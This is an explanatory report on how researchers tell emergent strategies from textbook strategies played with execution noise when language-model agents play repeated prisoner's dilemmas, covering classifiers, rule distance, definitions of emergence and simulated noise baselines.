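# Emergent strategies in language-model agents: telling a new strategy from classification noise in repeated games

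## Repeated games, textbook strategies and what an observer can see

Language-model agents are programs in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses actions as well as words. To study how these agents treat one another, researchers often have them play repeated games, in which the same players face a small, exactly specified conflict of interest round after round. Game theorists have studied these games for decades and have named many strategies for playing them, so a researcher can compare an agent's play with the known strategies and identify which one it resembles. Sometimes the play does not closely resemble any of them. The agent may then be following an emergent strategy, a stable rule that no one told it to follow and that the known strategies do not explain, or it may be following a known strategy with a few mistakes.

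### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard payoffs, in points. The first number in each cell goes to the player whose choices label the rows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
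|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does: 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players reason this way, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. The dilemma depends on the order of the four payoffs much more than on their exact values. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 that each agent should minimise, and the players have the same incentive to defect.

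Repetition changes the reasoning because defecting now can reduce a player's later payoffs. Suppose the other player uses Grim Trigger, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects in every later round. Suppose the game ends after each round with probability *w*, and so lasts 1/*w* rounds on average. A player who always cooperates expects 3/*w* points. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + (1 − *w*)/*w*. Cooperation earns more whenever *w* is below one half. At *w* = 0.1, for example, the expected totals are 30 points for cooperating and 14 for defecting.

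A known last round weakens this argument. Players can defect in that round without retaliation, and players who foresee this have less reason to cooperate in the round before. Many experiments with language models use a fixed, announced length of ten rounds.

### How a language model plays

A language model reads and writes text, so the researcher has to describe the game in words and translate the model's answer back into a move. Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, prompted the model with the payoff table written as sentences, the record of earlier rounds and a question. They then added both players' answers and scores to the record and asked again. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) presents a software framework for games of this kind. Han and colleagues ran their games on it, as did Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025)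 in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*.

The amount of game history in the prompt limits which strategies an agent can follow. Huynh and colleagues included every earlier round. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, ran thirty-round games but showed the model only the latest ten rounds. Pal and colleagues showed only the previous round in their main experiment.

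Converting an agent's text reply into a move can also introduce errors. In Han and colleagues' study, the agents reply in free text and a program searches the reply for one of the two options. If it finds neither, it repeats the query up to twice, and after a third failure it records a defection. Han and colleagues set a tolerance of 2 per cent for these default moves. If they occurred independently at that rate, about 18 per cent of ten-round records would contain at least one defection that the model never chose.

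### A strategy and its trace

A strategy is a rule that maps the history of a game to the next action, or to a probability for each action. An observer never sees the rule, only the decisions it produces. Han and colleagues call the sequence of decisions that one agent makes in one repeated game an agent-game. An agent-game shows what the rule prescribes only for the histories that occurred in that game.

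Huynh and colleagues compared agents with four textbook rules, the canonical strategies. Always Cooperate and Always Defect explain themselves. A Tit-for-Tat player opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move. A Win-Stay-Lose-Shift player repeats its own last move after a good payoff (5 or 3 points) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). Each strategy amounts to one row of a table, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

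| | First move | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always Defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | C | C | D | D | C |
| Tit-for-Tat | C | C | D | C | D |

To see how an observer works back from moves to rules, take an invented game of six rounds:

| Round | Previous round | Agent | Opponent | Strategies that still fit the agent |
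|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | C | C | Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift |
| 2 | both cooperated | C | D | the same |
| 3 | only the opponent defected | D | C | Tit-for-Tat, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift |
| 4 | only the agent defected | C | C | Tit-for-Tat |
| 5 | both cooperated | C | D | Tit-for-Tat |
| 6 | only the opponent defected | D | D | Tit-for-Tat |

The agent cooperated in its opening move, which rules out Always Defect, and defected in round 3, which rules out Always Cooperate. Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift prescribe different moves in only two columns of the table of rules. The observer can tell them apart because one of those columns came up in round 4, when the agent went back to cooperating right after a profitable defection, as Tit-for-Tat prescribes.

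Han and colleagues point out that ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift exactly, so no method can separate them on that evidence. An agent following any of these rules keeps cooperating as long as its opponent does. Long runs of mutual defection also make strategies hard to tell apart. Das and Dube had a language model play against fixed opponents and probed, at each sentence of its reasoning, which kind of opponent it thought it was facing. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook Tit-for-Tat for Always Defect. This may not be a reasoning error, since the two opponents make identical moves over ten rounds of mutual defection.

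### Memory-one strategies and execution noise

All four canonical strategies are memory-one, meaning that each move after the first depends only on what both players did in the previous round. Five probabilities describe any such strategy, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. In the column order above, Tit-for-Tat is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is (1, 1, 0, 0, 1). If each probability must be 0 or 1, there are 2⁵ = 32 memory-one strategies, and eight of them cooperate in every round against a player who always cooperates. If the probabilities can also take values between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many.

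Grim Trigger is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) in this format. Generous Tit-for-Tat is Tit-for-Tat that occasionally forgives a defection. The version in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) forgives 10 per cent of the time, which gives (1, 1, 0.1, 1, 0.1). Neither is among the four canonical strategies, and there are many others. Singh (2025) set language models against 240 established strategies in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*.

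Pal and colleagues measured the five numbers directly by putting each of the five situations to a model fifty times and counting the answers. The numbers for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B were (1, 1, 0.26, 0.98, 0.56), a form of Generous Tit-for-Tat, and OpenAI's GPT-4o matched Grim Trigger. This method gets much closer to the rule than watching a game does. But each question was asked in isolation, and a model might behave differently when it can see a whole game.

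Some simple rules depend on more than the previous round. When Pal and colleagues announced a length of exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and in no earlier round. It defected after mutual cooperation in the last round but cooperated after mutual cooperation in earlier rounds, so no memory-one strategy could produce the pattern reliably. An observer who considered only the four canonical strategies would find one unexplained move at the end of each game, although the move makes sense for a player who knows which round is the last.

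An unexplained move can also be a slip, in which a player does the opposite of what its rule prescribes. Execution noise is the probability of a slip in each round. We can expect some in language models, since a model that samples its words at random may answer the same question differently a second time. At 5 per cent noise, the probability that a ten-round agent-game contains no slips is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. At 20 per cent noise, it is about 11 per cent.

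A slip can also change the moves that follow it. Suppose two Tit-for-Tat players cooperate for three rounds, and then one defects by mistake in round 4. In round 5 the other player retaliates while the first cooperates, in round 6 they swap moves, and they keep swapping every round after that. The first player's ten moves are C C C D C D C D C D. An observer who saw only those moves might think the player's strategy was to alternate. With the opponent's moves as well, the observer could check each move against the table of rules and find that nine follow Tit-for-Tat and one does not.

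### What a classifier's probabilities mean

Going through a table by hand gives an exact answer when play is free of noise. For noisy play, researchers train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into a fixed list of classes. Huynh and colleagues generated artificial games with the four canonical strategies, at execution noise of 0 and 5 per cent, so they knew the right label for each game. They trained several kinds of classifier on these games and preferred a neural network that processes the rounds in order. Han and colleagues later trained a network of the same type, which correctly classified 98.5 per cent of the artificial games held back from training. Its accuracy fell to 93.6 per cent at 10 per cent noise and 81.1 per cent at 20 per cent, noise levels it had not been trained on.

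For each agent-game, the network returns four probabilities, one per class, which add up to 1. The highest is the classifier's confidence. The network has no fifth class for "something else", so these probabilities rest on the assumption that the player is using one of the four strategies.

If the agent in the six-round game defects in round 5 instead of cooperating, and nothing else changes, no canonical strategy fits exactly. Tit-for-Tat misses one round and the other three strategies miss three each. With 5 per cent noise, each additional miss makes a strategy 0.95/0.05 = 19 times less likely, so two additional misses make it 361 times less likely. If all four strategies were equally likely to begin with, an ideal classifier would give Tit-for-Tat a probability of 1/(1 + 3/361), or about 99 per cent.

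A rule of playing Tit-for-Tat but defecting after the opponent has cooperated twice in a row also fits all six rounds, without assuming a slip. Six rounds are poor evidence for such a rule, and most people would rightly think a slip more likely. But the 99 per cent figure is not evidence against the rule, because the calculation did not include it. By contrast, ten rounds of mutual cooperation would leave three strategies with a probability of about a third each, so confidence would be low even for very ordinary play. A trained network only approximates these ideal figures, but its output is limited to the same closed list of strategies.

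A real game has the same ambiguity. Das and Dube print a thirty-round game in which their model faced an opponent that always cooperated. The model cooperated for seven rounds, defected in the eighth and never cooperated again. Under the table of rules, this is Win-Stay-Lose-Shift with a single slip in round 8. After the slip, defection kept earning the temptation payoff of 5 points, and a Win-Stay-Lose-Shift player repeats a move that scores well. One slip in thirty rounds is not unusual at 5 per cent noise. But the model may instead have inferred that its opponent would cooperate whatever it did, and then exploited it. The moves alone fit both explanations. Das and Dube's probes favour the second, because in games against this opponent the model's leaning towards defection rose sharply once it had identified the opponent's strategy.

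In both of these games, the play is at least close to a canonical strategy. Language models often play less like any canonical strategy than this. In Han and colleagues' corpus of ten-round games, most agent-games match no canonical strategy cleanly, and those of Claude Haiku 4.5 depart from the nearest one in roughly two rounds out of ten. Huynh and colleagues proposed setting aside the games that their classifier labelled with a confidence below 0.9 and examining them for emerging behaviour. When an agent's play fits no class well, the agent may have arrived at a new strategy, or the label may be wrong.

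## Deciding in advance what would count as an emergent strategy

Anyone who searches the low-confidence games for a new strategy first has to decide what would count as one. The word "emergent" has at least four meanings in writing about language models. It can mean that the prompt did not instruct the behaviour, that weaker models do not show it, that it arises only when agents interact, or that it is missing from the analyst's list of classes.

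Play can be emergent in one of these senses and in none of the others. Suppose a researcher tells an agent to follow Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the opponent first defects and then defects for the rest of the game. The opponent is a fixed script that defects in rounds 3, 5, 7 and 9 of a ten-round game, so the agent cooperates in the first three rounds and defects in the other seven. An older and much weaker model makes the same moves when it gets the same instruction. The prompt dictated this play, a weak model can produce it, and it needs no second agent. But each of the four canonical strategies differs from this play in at least three of the ten rounds, so an analyst with only those four classes would find that none of them fits. If the analyst added Grim Trigger to the list, the same play would no longer count as emergent.

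Real play is harder to classify. In the ten-round games of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in the first round, stayed above 54 per cent through round 9, and never cooperated in round 10. The prompt gave the payoffs, the number of rounds and the history, but did not suggest defecting at the end. No canonical strategy uses the round number. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash never cooperated more than 18.5 per cent of the time in any round, so it had little cooperation to withdraw. Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour is therefore arguably emergent in three of the four senses. It also matches a reputation-building equilibrium that Kreps and colleagues described long before language models existed, in which a player builds trust and exploits it in the last round.

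### Weak emergence and emergence with scale

The philosopher Bedau (1997) proposed a form of emergence that he called innocent in *Weak Emergence*. As *Strengthening Weak Emergence* summarises the account, a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the system's initial state and dynamics. Bedau illustrates the idea in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each follow a simple local rule.

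Play between two deterministic memory-one strategies does not meet this definition. Each round depends only on the one before, and a round has four possible outcomes, so play must repeat an earlier outcome by round 5 and cycle from there. Anyone can then work out what happens in round 1,000 without simulating the rounds in between. But nobody knows how to derive a language model's moves from its internal parameters except by running it, so almost anything it does would count as weakly emergent, even ten rounds of plain defection. This makes the definition too broad for finding new strategies.

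Weak emergence also has philosophical critics. Wilson objected in 2013 that it concerns what we can know about a system, not what the system is like, and *Strengthening Weak Emergence* offers a metaphysical reading in reply. The objection matters in practice because if someone found a shortcut for predicting a model's moves from its parameters, the model's strategy would stop being weakly emergent even though its play stayed the same.

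In machine learning, the word took on a different meaning when Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, used it for abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack. They argued that these abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion.

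Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all-or-nothing measures such as exact match rise sharply while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. The same could easily happen with strategies. Suppose four successive models follow some rule in 50, 70, 90 and 99 per cent of rounds. If their errors are independent, they match the rule exactly in about 0.1, 3, 35 and 90 per cent of ten-round games. The strategy would seem to appear suddenly on a chart of exact matches, but average departures from the rule per game would fall fairly steadily, from 5 to 3, 1 and 0.1.

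Others have since defended the jumps. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) denies that the abilities "evaporate" under other metrics, citing discontinuities that remain in modular arithmetic and some translation tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some smooth metrics, including the Brier score, measure the wrong thing. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On four-option questions where each option is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on the same option scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option a quarter scores 0.75, even though neither model's answers depend on the question.

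Researchers also dispute what drives the improvement. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews a proposal to define emergence by pre-training loss rather than by model size. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The paper also quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed abilities to memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt.

Requiring that a strategy be absent from weaker models before counting it as new seems a poor test. A small model could arrive at a new rule, and "weaker" is hard to define for play. For example, cooperation by OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation by successive Google models rose.

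Krakauer and colleagues reserve the word "emergent" for successful performance that comes with a new, compressed representation inside the network, one that predicts behaviour without the low-level detail. A possible example is a network that learned from nothing but legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal model of the board, although another study described that model as a "bag of heuristics". By this standard, no record of moves could ever establish an emergent strategy. That is too strict for researchers who have only game records, but they can still require a compressed description that predicts behaviour. A deterministic memory-one rule, which takes five yes-or-no answers to specify, meets this requirement if it predicts a hundred moves, but a "rule" that simply lists ten moves does not.

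### Testing for coordination between agents

The sense of emergence that concerns interaction has its own statistical tests. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. Synergistic information is available from several sources together and from none of them alone. For two sources *X*₁ and *X*₂ and a target *Y*, the total information divides into four parts:

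*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + synergistic

A textbook strategy can have as much synergy as the measure allows, so synergy is evidence that parts work jointly but has no bearing on whether a strategy is new. Suppose the sources are the two players' last moves, each as random as a coin flip, and the target is the agent's next move. A Tit-for-Tat player copies its opponent, so the opponent's last move supplies the full one bit as unique information and the player's own move supplies none. A Win-Stay-Lose-Shift player cooperates when both players made the same move and defects when they did not. Neither move alone helps predict its next move, but the two together determine it, so the whole bit is synergistic.

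The result also depends on what the analyst treats as the parts, the target and the timescale, as Riedl and Rosas acknowledge. In Riedl (2025), *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, the parts were ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden number. The agents did not know the group's size or the others' guesses, and after each round they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten react to "too high" the same way, the sum overshoots and swings back and forth, so it helps for agents to take on different roles.

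Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Agents in the control condition received only the rules. In another condition each agent also had a persona, with an occupation and personality traits, and in the last they had personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. One of the tests took the group's error *V*, the difference between the sum and the target, and asked how well it predicted the next error compared with the individual agents' contributions *X*ₖ:

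score = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

A positive score means that the group's error contains more information about its own future than the sum of the members' separate contributions. Small samples inflate such measures, so Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its data. One shuffle mixed up the agents' identities. Another shifted their records in time, which kept each agent's pattern but disrupted the alignment between agents.

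Only about 3.5 per cent of the groups had a *p*-value below 0.05, fewer than chance would produce, but when Riedl combined all the groups' *p*-values with Fisher's method, the result was below 10⁻¹⁶. Both results are possible because Fisher's method adds up weak evidence across groups. If all 600 groups had a *p*-value of 0.2, none would be significant, but Fisher's statistic would be about 1,931, where chance predicts 1,200 with a standard deviation of 49. The test therefore supports a claim about the groups as a whole and does not identify any particular group as coordinated. A slight bias in the shuffled data would also add up over 600 groups, so the further checks are important. After a correction for bias, the scores were still above zero in all three conditions, though the evidence was only modest (*p* = 0.02) where agents were told to think about others.

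That instruction did clearly affect another measure. Sets of three agents jointly predicted the group's next error in this condition (*p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) but did not detectably do so in the other two. The overall success rate did not differ significantly between conditions. Riedl studied a single task and notes that these quantities are difficult to estimate from short records. The test is also limited for the present question because it detects coordination without recovering the rule that any agent follows.

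### Five conditions

None of these accounts provides a test that can be applied directly to a record of moves, but a working standard can draw on them. The standard applies to a candidate, meaning a pattern of play that has been proposed as a new strategy but not yet tested. Its first condition is that the prompt does not contain the candidate's rule, which a researcher can check by reading the prompt. Checking the other conditions requires data.

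| Condition | Observation that would fail it |
|---|---|
| The play depends on the history of the game | The agent cooperates equally often whatever the players did before |
| It recurs in fresh games | In new games under the same settings, the pattern is no more common than the noise baseline |
| The rule predicts unseen moves better than known strategies with noise | Known strategies, or a mixture of them, predict those moves at least as well once slips are allowed for |
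| The rule is not already known | A published strategy prescribes the same moves |
| The rule survives changes that leave the game the same | The pattern disappears when the researcher renames the options or rescales the payoffs |

The noise baseline is what known strategies plus execution noise would produce under the same conditions and the same analysis.

Gemini 3 Pro's last-round defection would do well on recurrence, since neither it nor Gemini 3.1 Pro ever cooperated in round 10. It fails as an emergent strategy because the rule is already known. It is less clear whether the defection depends on history, because averages for each round cannot rule out a fixed script of nine cooperations and a defection, which would respond only to the round number.

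Pooling data across agents can also make their moves appear to depend on history. If half the agents always cooperate and half always defect, an agent's last move perfectly predicts its next one in the pooled data, even though no agent is responding to anything. Han and colleagues found that agents' moves depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's in all five models they studied. Pooling is a concern here because they describe two of the models, Qwen and Grok, as switching between unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. To show that agents respond to history, a researcher needs to see the same agent setup behave differently after different histories.

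A candidate strategy must predict unseen moves because some rule will fit any given record of moves exactly. For ten moves, for example, the rule could simply list the move made in each round. A good fit to the games that suggested a candidate is therefore almost no evidence for it, and only other games can test it.

The requirement that a strategy survive equivalent changes is the most contestable of the five criteria. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change the incentives, yet all five models changed their play when Han and colleagues did this. Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 per cent across ten payoff scales. Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged only from 37 to 45 per cent, but the share of its games that fitted exactly one canonical strategy fell from 17.9 per cent at the two smallest scales to 3.5 per cent at the others. If a strategy had to survive every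 rescaling, even familiar strategies might not qualify in these models.

Without the condition, an accident of wording could pass for a strategy, so it seems better to keep it, name a limited set of changes beforehand, and restrict the claim to that set. A researcher should also separate how often a rule appears from what the rule is. If an agent follows a candidate rule in 40 per cent of games at one scale and 20 per cent at another, the rule may still be the same, but if the agent's response to a defection reverses, the rule is different.

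### Higher payoffs and human play

The standard here doesn't require a new strategy to earn more than the known ones, because a strategy's earnings in a repeated game depend on its opponent. Over ten rounds with the standard payoffs, Always Defect earns 50 points against Always Cooperate, 14 against Tit-for-Tat and 10 against itself. A new rule could come out ahead or behind depending on which opponents the researcher chose. Some people would still require higher earnings, and a rule that loses to everything may be of little interest. Krakauer and colleagues make successful performance part of emergence, and Riedl and Rosas tie it to task-relevant outcomes. But Riedl's results also count against treating success as a sign of emergence, since neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted a group's success, although the two in combination did. A researcher can report earnings separately for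 a stated set of opponents.

Huynh and colleagues framed their search around another proposed requirement, that the play differ from human play. This would matter to someone who wants to know whether models can stand in for people, but it has problems as a test of novelty. Models learn from human writing, so a rule that they were not instructed to follow and that nobody had described before might well resemble something people do. Human play also varies with the conditions of the game. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), unconditional defection made up 40 per cent of human play when players could not communicate and almost none when they could.

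Differences in estimated strategies can also be misleading. In the same experiments, the AI's estimated share of Tit-for-Tat was 90.3 per cent without communication. When players could talk before the game, it was 47.3 per cent, and the share of Grim Trigger was 42.9 per cent. *Playing Against the Machine* does not treat this as evidence that the AI changed its strategy. Tit-for-Tat and Grim Trigger make the same moves while both players cooperate, and in the treatments with communication fewer than one round in six helped tell strategies apart. A gap between human and AI shares could arise in the same way. Whether the AI plays differently from humans is a separate question, and answering it requires human data from matching games.

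### Why the standard has to come first

Choosing a standard after looking through the games is risky because a large collection of short games is certain to contain odd patterns. Ten rounds with two possible moves allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. Han and colleagues collected 20,000 agent-games. If every move were a coin flip, each sequence would appear about 20 times on average, and the most common would probably appear around 35 times. A researcher who found 35 copies of an elaborate pattern could therefore reasonably mistake it for a strategy.

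A known strategy played with noise can produce the same unusual sequence many times. Suppose all 20,000 agent-games came from Always Cooperate with 5 per cent execution noise. The chance of defecting only in rounds 4 and 7 of a ten-round game is 0.05² × 0.95⁸, or about 0.17 per cent, so this sequence would appear about 33 times on average. The same is true of each of the 45 ways to place two defections in ten rounds. Some of these sequences, such as defecting in rounds 5 and 10, will look meaningful, and it is easy to think of a strategy that explains them afterwards.

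The choice of what to count makes this worse. If the researcher records both players' moves together, there are 2²⁰ possible records, slightly over a million, and the corpus has only 10,000 games, so many records will be unique. A researcher who is free to choose can therefore find striking repetition in one player's moves, or switch to both players' moves and find novelty that looks just as striking.

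Statistical corrections help only if the researcher knows how many comparisons to correct for. Testing each of the 1,024 sequences at the 5 per cent level would give about 51 false positives on average. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.00005. But if the researcher also tried several definitions of the pattern and dropped the ones that failed, there were more than 1,024 tests. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses a better procedure in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. It specifies in advance which pairs of conditions to compare, with 30 runs in each condition, and corrects across those comparisons separately for each model and outcome.

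For a search, the equivalent is to write down the five conditions with their thresholds, the list of known strategies, the range of noise levels and the changes that the rule must survive. The researcher then sets some games aside, looks for candidate strategies in the rest, and uses the reserved games only to test those candidates. Related games have to stay on the same side of this split. Han and colleagues repeated each game at all ten payoff scales with the same personas and the same requested random seeds, so their 20,000 agent-games form 1,000 sets of twenty. Splitting the agent-games at random would put games from the same set on both sides, and a fluke found in some of them could then seem to be confirmed by the others.

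## Testing whether known strategies with noise explain the candidates

A pattern among the low-confidence games may be just a textbook strategy with a few errors. To check, a researcher needs the noise baseline, which researchers usually get by simulating the experiment with players whose strategies are known.

### Simulating ordinary play

The researcher starts by estimating how often players slip. *Application: Strategy Frequency Estimation*, a textbook chapter by the economist James Bland, sets out the standard method. If a player has execution noise ε and *f* of its *n* moves agree with a strategy, the probability of the whole sequence under that strategy is

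(1 − ε)ᶠ × εⁿ⁻ᶠ

The value of ε that makes the moves most probable is the share of moves that disagree with the strategy. One participant in Bland's example data made 25 choices, of which 21 agreed with Always Defect and 13 with Tit-for-Tat. The estimated noise under Always Defect is therefore 4/25, or 16 per cent. At that rate, the 25 choices are about 577,000 times as probable under Always Defect as under Tit-for-Tat. If players may use different strategies, a mixture model estimates the share of players using each one, along with the noise.

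The researcher then simulates games in which the known strategies play at the estimated noise rates, matching the experiment's number of games, number of rounds and kinds of opponent. Opponents matter because they determine which histories a player encounters. *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* (2016) simulated about 17 million interactions between Tit-for-Tat and Grim Trigger players, with noise from 0 to 50 per cent. A noisy opponent cooperates and defects many times, so the other player responds to more kinds of history and its moves show more of its rule.

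The artificial games on which Han and colleagues trained their classifier would make a poor noise baseline, because the canonical strategies played random opponents in those games, while each language model in the experiment played a copy of itself. Simulating both players is also better than replaying the opponents' recorded moves, because recorded moves can't include retaliation for the simulated player's mistakes.

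The last step is to run the whole analysis, including the classifier, the confidence threshold and the search for candidates, on the artificial games. Suppose the search of the real data found a pattern that recurs in 31 of 400 agent-games. The researcher simulates the experiment 999 times, analyses each simulated corpus in the same way, and finds that 24 of them contain some pattern at least as common. Adding the real corpus to both counts gives a *p*-value of (24 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.025.

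The researcher picked out the candidate pattern after seeing the data, so the fair comparison is with the most striking pattern in each simulated corpus, whether or not the two patterns match. Counting only exact copies would make the candidate look much more surprising than it is.

### Rule distance and the noise it implies

Some of the comparison needs no simulation. Han and colleagues count the rounds in which an agent's move differs from the one that strategy *k* prescribes:

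*d*ₖ = Σₜ 1[*a*ₜ ≠ πₖ(*h*ₜ)]

Here *a*ₜ is the agent's move in round *t*, *h*ₜ is the history before that round, and πₖ(*h*ₜ) is the move strategy *k* prescribes after that history. The bracket equals 1 if the two moves differ and 0 if they agree. The rule distance is the smallest *d*ₖ among the four canonical strategies. Because the formula uses the actual history, a slip counts only once against the player's own strategy, even if it sets off a long run of retaliation.

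At a noise rate of ε per round, the chance of at least one slip in ten rounds is 1 − (1 − ε)¹⁰. That is 40 per cent at 5 per cent noise, 65 per cent at 10 per cent and 89 per cent at 20 per cent. These figures are upper limits on the share of unmatched games, which no canonical strategy fits exactly, because a slip can turn one strategy's moves into another's. For example, an Always Defect player who cooperates by mistake in the first round against a constant defector makes the same ten moves as Tit-for-Tat.

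In Han and colleagues' full corpus, which adds a sixth model to the five in their main analysis, about 14,300 of the 24,000 agent-games (60 per cent) fit no textbook strategy exactly. Noise of roughly 9 per cent could produce that share, so it is not much evidence that any agent has a new strategy.

A single rate of 9 per cent does not fit everything, though. It implies an average rule distance of at most 0.9 rounds, and the average across the corpus is 1.3. The models also differ a great deal. Han and colleagues divide each model's mean rule distance by the ten rounds of a game to get an implied noise rate:

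| Model | Mean rule distance (rounds out of ten) | Implied noise | Chance of at least one slip in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.73 | 7.3% | 53% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.74 | 7.4% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.03 | 10.3% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.08 | 10.8% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.07 | 20.7% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 2.12 | 21.2% | 91% |

The rate implied for Grok would give GPT-5.4 Nano a mean rule distance of at most 0.73 rounds, about a third of its actual distance.

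Even these implied rates are probably too low. The strategy an agent is really following can't be closer to its moves than the nearest strategy on the list, and it may be further away. If two players chose their moves by coin toss for ten rounds, each player's moves would differ from any given strategy in five rounds on average, but from the nearest of the four in only about 3.3. The method would give a noise rate of 33 per cent when the true rate is 50 per cent. A longer list makes the error larger. With all 32 deterministic memory-one strategies on it, the nearest would be only about two rounds away. To correct for this, a researcher can simulate the known strategies at many noise rates and pick the rate that reproduces the observed rule distance.

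### Why different noise rates are the simpler explanation

When models differ this much, the researcher should first try giving each model its own noise rate. This adds one parameter per model, whereas a new memory-one rule adds five and assumes the model found a strategy nobody had listed.

Economists routinely make the same allowance for people. In Bland's chapter, the estimated noise in six versions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma ranges from 3 to 14 per cent. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) also estimates a separate noise rate for each version of its experiment. In *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method*, Bland (2020) compared 60 plausible specifications and selected one that lets the distribution of noise rates differ between strategies. The implied rates for four of the six language models fall within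 the human range in Bland's chapter. The rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano are higher, but the human estimates used a list of six strategies, and a longer list tends to lower the estimated noise.

One rate per model may still be too few. At the largest payoff scale, Qwen's play departs from the nearest strategy in 1.14 rounds on average, which implies noise of at least 11.4 per cent. At that rate, no more than about 30 per cent of its agent-games should be free of slips, but 42 per cent match exactly one canonical strategy. Slips that happened to land on another strategy could close part of this gap. It seems more likely that some of Qwen's games are much noisier than others, since they cover five prompt languages and two personas. (The persona is a line in the prompt that tells the agent it is cooperative or selfish.)

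This approach can explain almost anything if the noise rate is high enough. If agents play canonical strategies with 20 per cent noise and a tenth of them switch to a new strategy that never matches a canonical one, the share of unmatched games rises only from about 89 to 90 per cent. Han and colleagues call random flips a coarse abstraction of why a model departs from a rule, and they mention reasoning about the end of the game as another possible cause. Even when a noise rate reproduces the number of departures, the departures may not be random.

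### Departures that noise cannot imitate

With constant noise, a player slips as often in round 10 as in round 4, and as often after a defection as after mutual cooperation. A player following an unlisted rule usually departs from the listed strategies at particular times. Bland's formula can't detect this pattern on its own because it uses only the total number of departures.

The round number is an obvious variable to check because many prompts announce the game's length, and some, like the one in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, also number each round. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) found that the effect of personality on Llama players' penalties was especially visible when the players knew the number of rounds.

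In a hypothetical example, an agent plays 200 ten-round games against opponents who always cooperate. The researcher fits models to 100 games and holds back the rest. In the games used for fitting, the agent departs from Always Cooperate in 18 of the 900 moves before the last round and in 82 of the 100 last-round moves. These 100 departures in 1,000 moves give an estimated noise rate of 10 per cent, which is unremarkable. In the held-out games, the agent departs 27 times before the last round and 78 times in it.

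The researcher can now compare a model with a constant error rate to one with a separate error rate for the last round. Each model's score is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the held-out moves, so a score closer to zero is better.

| | Constant error rate | Separate rate for the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted departures, rounds 1 to 9 | 10% | 2% |
| Predicted departures, round 10 | 10% | 82% |
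| Score on 100 held-out games | −336 | −176 |

The second model scores 1.6 better per game, which makes a typical game about five times as probable.

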